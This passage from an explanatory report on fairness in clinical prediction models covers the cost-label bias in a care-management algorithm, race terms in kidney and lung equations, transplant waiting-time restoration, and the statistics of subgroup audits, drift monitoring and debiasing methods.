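Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the team found that chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected enrolment, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement. Still, a hospital should not assume that a doctor's review will correct a bias in the scores.

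### Changing the label

The team then trained three models in the same way but with different labels: total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The table shows how much of each outcome the 3% of held-out patients with the highest scores accounted for.

| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
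|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicts total cost and the one that predicts chronic conditions perform almost equally well when judged by avoidable cost, but predicting chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top group. The chronic-conditions model captures less of the total spending, but that is a small loss if the programme aims to keep sick people out of hospital.

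After finishing the analysis, the team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the method unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

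The replication largely removes the objection that the original hospital was unusual. It is still evidence about scores, though, and researchers would have to follow the patients enrolled under the new label to find out whether they benefited.

The immediate follow-up to these results was voluntary. NIHCM's *Research Insights* reported that the researchers offered other developers free help with removing bias. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped companies would run basic audits before a product reached patients. Many fairness studies still identify bias without offering a way to reduce it, including 43% of those in Liu and colleagues' 2025 review.

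### The race term in kidney equations

Unlike the health-cost algorithm, the standard American equations for kidney function used race. Laboratories rarely measure how fast the kidneys filter blood, so they estimate it from creatinine, age and sex. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower value means worse function.

Before 2021, laboratory reports typically gave one estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) for Black patients and another for everyone else, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). For Black patients, one common equation multiplied the result by 1.21 and another by 1.159, because Black participants in earlier studies had higher creatinine levels. Researchers attributed these levels to greater muscle mass, an idea that Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call a misconception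 in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*.

Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. The factor would have raised a Black patient's eGFR from 18 to 20.9 (18 × 1.159), so the patient could not have started accumulating time until their kidneys deteriorated further.

The simplest remedy was to delete the race factor. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that this would classify another 981,038 Black adults as having at least moderate kidney disease, raising the share of Black adults with that classification from 5.8% to 10.4%. In 2021, American kidney organisations instead recommended a new equation fitted without race.

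The new equation moved some people into the diseased range and others out of it. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* found that more than 5 million American adults changed disease stage. The share with an eGFR below 60, the usual cutoff for moderate disease, rose from 7.1% to 9.9% among Black people and fell from 7.5% to 5.9% among non-Black people. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* found that 2,409 Black adults in the US military health system moved into the diseased range and 8,383 non-Black adults moved out of it.

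Whether removing race made the kidney function equation fairer depends on what one compares. The developers checked the old and new equations against directly measured filtration in about 4,000 people. The old equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Removing race widened the gap in error between the groups from about 3 units to nearly 8.

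*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, a 2023 defence of the old approach, makes the strongest objection to removing race from the eGFR equation. It points out that the same eGFR now corresponds to different real kidney function in Black and non-Black patients. Underestimating a patient's kidney function can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or rule out a useful drug, while overestimating it can delay a diagnosis or expose the patient to an unsafe treatment. The paper also criticises the switch for leaving no time for debate. By late October 2022, 70% of recent laboratory reports in one large database used the new equation.

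Supporters of the change reply that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's biology. They also point out that the old error delayed treatment for a group that already had high rates of kidney failure. Their case is stronger for transplants than for drug doses, because an overestimate could delay a Black patient's transplant by years.

Measuring cystatin C, another blood marker, alongside creatinine reduces the conflict. An equation that uses both markers but not race is off by a median of 0.1 units for Black patients and 2.9 for others. The cystatin C test is less widely available than the creatinine test, but its cost may be easier to justify than choosing which group should bear the larger error.

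### Giving back waiting time

Black patients who had already lost waiting time did not get it back when the eGFR equation changed. In December 2022, the board of the national transplant network approved a policy to restore it. HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that, from 5 January 2023, hospitals had to review their lists and backdate the waiting times of affected Black candidates.

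Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the wait time modification policy began, using data on 181,314 transplant candidates. Of these, 21,119 received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports a rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. According to HCPLive, the 95% confidence interval for the rise was 3.5 to 7.0.

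The study was not a randomised trial, but rates did not jump similarly among other candidates, which makes it more likely that the policy caused the rise. Afterwards, rates declined by about 0.1 transplants per 1,000 listings per month in both groups, so the decline probably has a cause that affects both. The policy helps only people who reached the waiting list, and ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* describes barriers to getting listed as a continuing problem.

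Obayemi and colleagues studied the policy at one large Chicago transplant centre. The transplant network's list contained 274 Black candidates who might qualify, but only 109 of them (40%) got waiting time back, gaining 2.7 years on average. Of the rest, 61 had died, left the list or already received a transplant, and 104 got nothing because the centre could not find the old laboratory results it needed. These missing records are a good reason for hospitals to keep a model's inputs and scores as well as its final decisions.

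Lung-function tests raised a similar problem. Doctors compare how much air a patient can breathe out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Many reference equations also used race and set a lower expectation for Black patients, which made their results look healthier. In 2023, a workshop panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society concluded that doctors should stop considering race when interpreting these tests, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*. As with kidney tests, a worse result can bring earlier treatment, but it can also count against a patient who needs an operation. Hospitals now also have legal duties concerning tools that use race.

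### More recent audits

Newer reports give subgroup results more often, but their conclusions need checking against the numbers. *P-WIN deployment* describes a machine-learning model that warns staff in a children's intensive care unit of critical deterioration. It reports almost the same sensitivity for boys (72%) and girls (73%), and modestly higher sensitivity for children with private insurance (76%) than for those on Medicaid (71%), the public programme for people on low incomes.

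Sensitivity was 83% for White children (95% confidence interval 72% to 93%) and 57% for Black children (33% to 81%). The P value was .07, above the usual threshold of .05, and the report concluded that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups".

That conclusion is too strong. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 50 percentage points. The observed gap of 26 points is as large as the gap for the invented alarm in the first section, a gap most readers would probably call unfair. The hospital has not proved that the model works worse for Black children, but it has good reason to collect more data.

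This does not mean that the hospital should switch P-WIN off. Even simplified versions of the model outperformed the unit's previous warning tool and staff huddle assessments in every category of deterioration. If the older methods missed even more of the Black children who deteriorated, going back to them would be worse for those children. Checking this would require the same subgroup figures for the older methods.

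*Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* tested three existing models for detecting transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. Of 3,416 patients with heart failure, 177 had the disease. Prevalence was 19% in Black patients and 3% to 5% in other groups. For Black patients, all three models met the study's equal opportunity criterion, which compared the share of cases missed. Because prevalence differed so much, a positive result could still be much more reliable for Black patients than for others.

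The study judged disparities by the "80% rule". Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, trace this rule to American employment guidance, under which each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule can give odd results when auditors apply it to missed cases. Miss rates of 10% and 13% would fail, because 10 is 77% of 13. Miss rates of 40% and 48% would pass, although the gap is larger and the model is much worse for both groups.

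### Access, timing and the choice of groups

Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted (cost) and the patients' later health records. Outside researchers rarely get all of this for a commercial product. With only the scores and health records, Obermeyer and colleagues could have shown that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but only guessed that the choice of label was the cause. Hospitals have better access to their own data, though an audit takes a lot of staff time.

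By the time anyone can study a tool in use, it has already affected patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model ran in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had a sensitivity of 33%, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had not noticed the poor performance because they see alerts one patient at a time. Evaluation after launch remains uncommon. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* analysed 20 emergency-department studies for real-world evaluation and found that only two assessed a tool after implementation.

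Using a tool also changes the data auditors later rely on. If an alarm leads to treatment that prevents a crisis, the alarm may be recorded as false. Two groups could then appear to have different false positive rates only because staff responded faster to one. Obermeyer and colleagues faced a similar problem, since the care programme might have improved the health of the patients with the highest scores. They ran several checks and ruled out a large effect, but many audits don't include such checks.

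Auditors find disparities only in the groups they compare. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a review in which only 5 of 84 studies of surgical decision support included any equity analysis. In Liu and colleagues' review, religion and sexual orientation each appeared once. Obermeyer and colleagues could not study people with more than one racial or ethnic identity because of how they assigned patients to racial groups. The P-WIN analysis left out subgroups with fewer than ten deterioration events, so it does not show whether the alarm works for the smallest groups of children.

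## When subgroup results can reveal a real difference

Subgroup reporting means publishing a model's performance separately for stated groups of patients, with sample sizes and uncertainty. Small groups are a common problem, as they were in the P-WIN study. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, note that the idea is simple but involves many choices, some of which affect the results. A hospital that makes those choices in advance can also work out the smallest gap its data could detect, which for many groups would be very large.

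### Taking the measurement

A hospital testing an alarm on past patients' records should first write down which groups it will compare. Someone who looks at the results first can usually find a grouping that makes the alarm look fair, or one that makes it look terrible. Software such as *meval* (2025) searches combinations of characteristics and displays the groups with the most striking gaps. This is a good way to find possible disparities, but a group picked for its large gap will tend to look less extreme in new patients, so the hospital should confirm the gap on fresh data.

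The hospital should also fix the decision threshold in advance. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, say the choice should have a clinical, economic or biological reason. A threshold chosen only to maximise a statistic would differ in another sample from the same population. They recommend checking a range of acceptable thresholds, which also makes it harder for a developer to pick a value at which two groups happen to match.

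Next, the hospital counts the flagged and unflagged patients among the ill and the healthy in each group, and calculates sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value. It needs several measures because a model can do well on one and badly on another. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease* describes a model that predicts which patients will not respond to the drug infliximab. Among 22 patients under 16, its AUROC was 1.000 but its sensitivity was zero. The two non-responders had the highest scores in the group, but both scores were below the threshold. In the oldest group, which had only four patients, sensitivity was 100%. The paper rightly draws no conclusion about fairness from such small groups.

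Each result then needs an interval. The usual 95% interval is the observed proportion plus or minus

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For sensitivity, p is the share of cases the model caught and n is the number of cases in the group. The formula is unreliable in small groups. For the four oldest Crohn's patients, the model caught all four cases, so p is 1 and the margin is zero, even though four patients are too few for certainty. Whittle and colleagues describe a correction, the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures. Four out of four becomes six out of eight, and the interval runs from about 45% to 100%.

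Testing many groups also produces false findings. Two sexes, four age bands and six ethnic categories make 48 combined groups. Even if the alarm worked equally well for all 48, separate tests at the 5% level would flag two or three on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged groups. It sorts the P values from smallest to largest and compares each with a progressively higher limit. With five tests, the limits are .01, .02, .03, .04 and .05. If the P values are .004, .012, .021, .045 and .20, uncorrected tests flag four groups and the corrected procedure flags three. But the correction makes real gaps harder to find, so the hospital should publish the uncorrected intervals as well.

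Groups that are too small to judge belong in the report too. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), evaluators tend to leave them out or merge them into a category such as "other", whose members may have little in common. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a 2024 guide in the *BMJ*, advises researchers to check key subgroups, "especially when sample sizes are large enough". This is sensible, but a developer could use it as an excuse to drop small groups without mentioning them.

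### How many cases are enough

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the condition, so a database of 10,000 patients can be a small sample. If the alarm catches 40 of a group's 50 cases, its sensitivity is 80% and the margin is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. The true figure could easily be 70% or 90%. Whittle and colleagues suggest an interval no wider than 10 points, which means a margin of 5. This requires

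0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.05)² = 246 cases.

At a prevalence of 5%, the hospital would need about 4,900 patients in that one group.

A fairness check compares two groups, and the uncertainty in the gap combines the uncertainty in both. The hospital also needs to know the minimum detectable effect, meaning the smallest true gap that a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a 5% significance test it is roughly

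2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of cases in each group, or in the smaller one if they differ. With a sensitivity of about 80%:

| Cases in each group | Patients in each group at 5% prevalence | Margin on each sensitivity | Margin on the gap | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 11 points | 16 points | 22 points |
| 246 | 4,920 | 5 points | 7 points | 10 points |
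| 1,005 | 20,100 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 5 points |

A hospital that wants a good chance of detecting a five-point gap between women and men therefore needs about 20,000 of each.

Even very large databases can contain too few outcomes in a subgroup to reveal a real difference. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.7 million operations on American veterans. Their initial test set had about 34,000 operations, roughly 2,600 of them on women. About 1% of patients died within 30 days, so the set probably included fewer than 30 women who died. The model's sensitivity for deaths was 8.6 points higher in women than in men, but the interval ran from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher.

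### Crossing sex, age and ethnicity

A model may fail mainly for a combined group, such as older Black women, and separate results for sex, age and ethnicity could miss this. But combining characteristics quickly leaves few cases in each group. The table below divides the hospital's 500 cases, assuming equal numbers of women and men and four age bands of equal size. The ethnic shares come from an American intensive care dataset in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a 2025 paper on planning prediction studies.

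| Group | Share of patients | Expected cases | Margin at 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 500 | 3.5 points |
| Women | 50% | 250 | 5 points |
| Black women | 4% | 20 | 18 points |
| Black women in one age band | 1% | 5 | Too few for the formula |
| Asian women in one age band | 0.25% | 1 | Too few for the formula |

To get 246 cases among Asian women in one age band, the hospital would need almost two million patients.

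*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a small group's result must be before a test can flag it. The paper applies this to the share of people who get a negative prediction, but the same reasoning works for sensitivity. Suppose an alarm normally catches 80% of cases. In a group with five cases, a one-sided test at the 5% level flags a problem only if the alarm catches one or none. Catching two of the five would pass, even though that is half the normal rate. With 50 cases, the test flags a problem if the alarm catches 34 (68%) or fewer.

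In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,099 patients to test a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Of these patients, 359 died, including 24 Black, nine Asian and eight Hispanic patients. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value and sensitivity across all thresholds. The model scored highest for Hispanic patients, at 0.76, but the interval ran from 0.43 to 0.99.

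The model performed significantly better for White patients (0.62, interval 0.56 to 0.67) than for Black patients (0.44, interval 0.23 to 0.63), so groups can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. However, this measure tends to be lower where deaths are rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died compared with 11% of the White patients, which may explain part of the gap.

Statisticians can improve estimates for small groups by borrowing information from related ones. The structured regression approach does this and produces usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, which is better than leaving those groups out. But if a model fails older Black women for a reason specific to them, an estimate that draws on data from Black men and older White women could hide the failure.

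*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling a group "unresolved" when the data can't establish a disparity. Its test detected a planted 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members, and in about 95% when it had 120. If someone suspects harm in a smaller group, the paper suggests looking at how the procedure works and which variables it uses. For example, anyone could see from the old kidney equations that the race factor raised Black patients' results.

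### A stress test on synthetic patients

In July 2026 Roy and colleagues published KAISEN, a complete audit procedure, along with their attempts to make it fail. They generated 48 datasets, using three random seeds for each of 16 diseases, with 12,000 artificial patients in each dataset. The patients differed in 15 characteristics, including race, sex, income, insurance and housing. The team built disparities into the data so it could check whether the audit found them.

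Because the study used simulated data, it can only show how an audit may go wrong, not how models treat real patients. Neighbourhood deprivation, for example, had the largest gap of the 15 characteristics because of how the team wrote the program that generated the data.

The team measured each gap as the larger of the differences in sensitivity and false positive rate between any two groups.

| Characteristic | Average gap | Ill patients in smallest group | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
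|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood deprivation | 54 points | 7 | 67 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 10 points | 112 | 17 points | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

The size of a gap only moderately predicted whether it would be significant. Across all 15 characteristics, the rank correlation between the gap and the number of diseases with a significant result was 0.56. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable effect raised the correlation to 0.78. The 11-point gap by age was never significant, but the data could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more, so the lack of significance is not evidence that the model worked equally well at all ages.

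The minimum detectable effect is still only a rough guide. Gaps by neighbourhood deprivation and disability were significant for every disease, even though they were smaller than this threshold. One likely reason is that the formula counts only ill patients, whereas a gap in false positive rates is calculated from healthy patients, who are more numerous.

Roy and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing the gap between insurance groups. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 points to 22. The other method, group recalibration, adjusts each group's scores so that predicted risks match observed frequencies. It reduced the gap in only 19 runs and widened it in 28, because changing the scores moves patients across the threshold in ways the method doesn't control. It did improve calibration in 33 runs, so an auditor who looked only at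 calibration would have judged it a success. Separate thresholds, however, are open to the earlier objection that they treat patients at the same risk differently.

Another step in the audit is meant to find the cause of a gap. It replaces suspect variables in the disadvantaged group with values typical of another group and measures how much the predictions change. It also measures how much the predictions differ from the recorded diagnoses. When the team supplied the right variables and introduced at most one cause, this step gave the correct answer in all 144 cases.

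In 48 cases where the model was relying on a misleading variable, the team then gave this step the wrong variables to test, and it never identified the cause. It reported no material disparity in 36 cases and attributed the disparity to the recorded diagnoses in the other 12, which would have misdirected investigators. Nothing in the output indicated a problem. A hospital that publishes such a finding therefore needs to list the variables it tested and explain why it chose them.

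### Watching for drift

A model that passes a fairness check today may fail it next year, because patients, treatments and recording habits change. KAISEN monitors the fairness gap with a cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control. For each batch of 1,200 patients, it calculates how far the gap exceeds its usual level, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit.

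Suppose the gap is normally 20 points, the allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 31. If the gap rises to 30 points, each batch adds 9.5 to the running total, and the alarm goes off after the fourth batch. By then the hospital has scored 4,800 patients with the worse model.

At the middle of the three settings tested, the monitor caught 40 of 48 planted changes and gave 27 false alarms. All 27 false alarms came from datasets with one random starting point, and seven of the eight misses came from datasets with a different one. The monitor sets its limit according to how much the gap normally fluctuates, so it set the highest limit in the noisiest data and missed real changes there. A limit that works in one hospital could therefore do badly in another, but three starting points are too few to establish how often this would happen.

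Davis and colleagues followed real patients for ten years after training their models, and found changes that are harder to interpret. In the model for pneumonia after surgery, the accuracy gap between Black and White patients widened. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups, but the gap remained. The calibration gap between women and men narrowed, but only because the model got worse for men. Tracking only the gap would have made this look like an improvement, so a hospital should chart each group's performance as well. Even with 1.7 million operations, the team had too few patients in other racial groups to follow them each quarter.

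### When unequal results are fair and equal results are not

Even a real performance gap between groups does not prove that a model is unfair. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider the best possible model, which predicts every patient's risk correctly given the available information. They show that its sensitivity and other measures will generally still differ between groups whose patients differ, however much data is collected.

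They propose what they call controlled evaluation, which weights patients so that the groups are alike in some respect before comparing them. The earlier example of a single threshold shows how it works. An alarm at 50% risk caught 60% of cases in one group and 83% in another, although the predicted risks were accurate in both. To match the second group's mix of risks, each patient in the first group gets a weight:

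| Predicted risk | Patients, first group | Patients, second group | Weight | Cases, first group | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80 | 160 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 1/3 | 24 | 8 |
| 2% | 800 | 800 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

After weighting, the alarm catches 120 of 144 cases in the first group, or 83%. The gap disappears, so the different mix of risks explains all of it. If a gap had remained, the hospital would have had reason to suspect that the same score meant different risks in the two groups.

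What to match on depends on why the groups differ. If the same symptoms carry the same risk in both groups but are more common in one, the hospital can match on symptoms. If the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, it can match on diagnosis, provided the model doesn't use group membership. If the disease looks different in the two groups, neither kind of matching works, and a model that uses group membership should usually predict better than one that doesn't.

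Controlled evaluation can also make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose a model predicts poorly for anyone with a certain symptom because the training data had few such patients, and the symptom is mostly found in one group. Matching on symptoms would remove the performance gap between groups from the results without improving anyone's predictions. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend reporting ordinary subgroup results as well. They also assume that fairness calls for accurate prediction in every group, an assumption that is less plausible when patients compete for limited places.

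Equal results can also mislead if some patients are missing from the records. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data included half of the ill people in one group but a quarter in the other, and 80% of the healthy people in both. If 100 people from each group all have a true risk of 20%, the data would include 10 ill and 64 healthy people from the first group, making their risk appear to be 14%. The data would include 5 ill and 64 healthy people from the second group, making their risk appear to be 7%.

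A model that uses group membership and fits these records perfectly will give people with the same risk different scores. An alarm set at 10% would go off for the first group but not the second. The model would still look perfectly calibrated in both groups, and no calculation on the same records could reveal the fault. Finding it requires outside knowledge of who is missing, such as from a survey that tests people whether or not they have seen a doctor.

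### What "no disparity found" has to include

*Eigen-guided transformer*, a 2026 paper on forecasting kidney disease, reports that the error for the worst-served group was 1.32 times that for the best-served group, and interprets this as "generally consistent and equitable predictive accuracy". The ratio is weak evidence for or against a real difference, because the best-served group was ten Asian patients and the results table has no uncertainty intervals.

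The usual significance test makes such claims too easy. It assumes there is no gap unless the data show one, so a developer is more likely to pass with a small sample. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a paper on insurance, uses equivalence testing instead. A model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap, usually 90%, lies within a tolerance set in advance. P-WIN's 26-point gap between White and Black children was not significant, but it would fail an equivalence test at any tolerance a hospital is likely to accept. A half-point gap in a huge database may be significant and still pass.

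Equivalence testing needs a lot of data. With 246 cases in each group and a sensitivity of about 80%, the 90% interval extends about six points on either side of the observed gap. A model could not pass at a tolerance of five points even if the two observed sensitivities were identical.

An adequate entry, with invented figures, might read:

> We fixed the version (3.1) and the threshold (20%) before testing. Sensitivity was 81% in women (818 of 1,010 cases) and 80% in men (960 of 1,200). The gap was 1 point (90% interval −2 to 4), within the 5-point tolerance that the safety committee set before testing. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 points. We compared sexes, four age bands and six ethnic categories. Results for Black (177 cases), Hispanic (88) and Asian patients (44) are unresolved. We counted only diagnosed cases, and we do not know whether missed diagnoses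 are more common in some groups.

At a prevalence of 5%, this entry would need data from about 44,000 patients, and even then it could not show whether differences in three ethnic groups are real. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests collecting more data on such groups, pooling them, or adopting rules that do not require statistical significance. A hospital could keep its existing checks for those patients even when the alarm does not sound.

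## Experiments that change the model or the patient's stated identity

Subgroup results can show that an alarm misses more cases in one group, but not why this happens or whether it can be fixed. Some researchers look for a fix by retraining or adjusting the model and comparing each group's results before and after. Others leave the model alone and change how a case describes the patient. This works well for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a researcher can change a word or two and run the case again.

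### Correcting a model before, during or after training

Liu and colleagues sort the corrections by the stage at which developers apply them, with reweighting coming before training. If a database has 900 patients from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one, the developer can count each patient in the smaller group nine times to give the two groups equal weight in training. This adds no information, since the model still learns about the smaller group from the same 100 people.

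Fairness-constrained training changes what the model optimises. The developer adds a penalty for the gap between groups, so that training minimises, for example,

share of cases missed + λ × gap in sensitivity,

where λ sets how much the gap matters. The three invented models compared earlier under the egalitarian and maximin rules show how much depends on λ. The original missed 18.4% of cases with a gap of 24 points, Y missed 20.8% with a gap of 8, and X missed 30.1% with a gap of 1. The original has the lowest total if λ is below 0.15, and Y has the lowest if λ is between 0.15 and about 1.3. Above that, X wins, so a developer who sets the penalty too high can level down without meaning to.

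Adversarial training is a variant that uses two networks. One predicts the disease, and the other predicts the patient's group from the first network's internal calculations. Training penalises the first network whenever the second predicts the group correctly, which pushes the first to discard information about the group.

In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, setting a separate threshold for each group after training narrowed gaps more reliably than recalibration did. However, this method requires the hospital to know each patient's group.

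### What the corrections achieved

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, compared several corrections on one task, detecting COVID-19 in emergency patients. They trained models on patients in Oxford, then tested them at three other English hospital trusts. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program earns rewards for correct answers, with rewards designed to counter ethnic bias. The table gives the standard deviation of sensitivity across ethnic groups, in percentage points, and the specificity, which is the share of uninfected patients whom the model correctly cleared.

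| Training method | Portsmouth: spread | Portsmouth: specificity | Birmingham: spread | Birmingham: specificity | Bedfordshire: spread | Bedfordshire: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 6.6 | 63.1% | 6.9 | 66.7% | 5.9 | 80.3% |
| Reweighted neural network | 5.6 | 65.0% | 7.0 | 72.5% | 5.7 | 83.4% |
| Adversarial training | 5.0 | 59.5% | 7.2 | 63.7% | Under 0.1 | 77.9% |
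| Reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 51.2% | 5.7 | 57.4% | 3.0 | 69.1% |

Reweighting did little for the neural network. When the team reweighted XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the spread grew at all three trusts, from 13.3 to 21.4 points at Portsmouth. Reinforcement learning did better on fairness but raised many more false alarms. For every 1,000 uninfected patients at Portsmouth, it would wrongly flag 488, compared with 369 for the ordinary network. Sensitivity there was about the same, so the test was worse overall, although detection was slightly more equal. Reinforcement learning without the fairness rewards had almost the same spread at Portsmouth (4.8 points), so the rewards may have contributed nothing at that trust.

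Chest X-rays gave more encouraging results, at least at first. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on images from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Adversarial training and a method that concentrates on the worst-served group both produced models that closed this gap with a similar AUROC.

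This also worsened the agreement between predicted and actual risk in some groups. Among models that identified normal X-rays, those with the smallest gaps in error rates tended to have the largest gaps in calibration. For age, the correlation was −0.85. The theorems on fairness criteria imply a conflict of this kind, and here it was large enough to matter when choosing a model.

### The dispute over levelling down

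Yang, Zhang and colleagues warn that enforcing equal error rates often lowers overall performance and can make a model worse for every group. In their X-ray experiments, the trade-off looked similar when they measured performance by the AUROC of the worst-served group. This is some evidence that the corrections did not harm only the patients who had been better served. Settling the question requires each group's miss rate before and after the correction, at the threshold the hospital will use, because neither an overall AUROC nor a gap between groups is enough.

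Suppose a model misses 10% of collapsed lungs in men and 20% in women, and a correction levels down by making it miss 20% in both. More men go untreated and no woman is better off, so the correction fails if the aim was to help women.

A defender of equality can reply that the gap itself is a harm. Women who learn that the hospital's test fails them twice as often may reasonably feel that the hospital values them less. They may also stop trusting it and come in later when they are ill. Where patients compete for scarce places, one group's more accurate scores can push the other group down the queue.

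The points about trust and scarce places are good, but in both cases the correction would help some women, so it would no longer be pure levelling down. A hospital could also test these claims, for example by checking whether more women attend. The insult is real, but few patients would want a doctor to miss a stranger's collapsed lung to spare them from it. The hospital could instead keep the more accurate model and have a radiologist read women's X-rays again while the developer collects better data.

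### Fairness at the next hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then tested their Boston models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were accurate in Boston were generally accurate elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. Only one of the outside datasets recorded race, so the results for race are weak evidence about hospitals in general.

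Moving a model to a new site can affect groups unequally even if the model was fair at the original site. One model trained in California wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate there, but on the Boston images the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Choosing the model with the smallest gap on its original data was therefore a poor way to get a fair model elsewhere. Across 42 tests on outside data, it worked better to choose models whose internal calculations contained the least information about patients' demographics. This may be because a model can use signs of age or race in an image as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and the shortcut fails where the link between group and disease is different. But this remedy doesn't suit every disease. Sex affects breast cancer risk, for example, so a model that ignored it would be worse.

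The COVID-19 results were better in this respect, since reinforcement learning reduced the spread in sensitivity at all three outside trusts. Those trusts belong to the same national health service as Oxford, which may have helped. A hospital that buys a "debiased" model still needs to repeat the subgroup tests on its own patients, even though sample size makes this difficult.

### Changing only the description

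In an identity-swap test, a researcher gives a language model the same case several times and changes only the patient's stated race, sex, income or housing. Real patients who differ in these ways also differ in their illnesses, their treatment and what doctors wrote about them, so a gap between groups can have many causes. The swap removes these other causes. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, a 2026 study, states that if a model gives two versions of a case different diagnoses, the change of identity caused the difference. The test does not show why the model responded to the change.

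Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently each time. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured this baseline variation by giving models the same prompt twice. One model, Ministral 3, gave a different pain rating the second time in 35% of cases. Without this baseline, a researcher could easily mistake random variation for bias.

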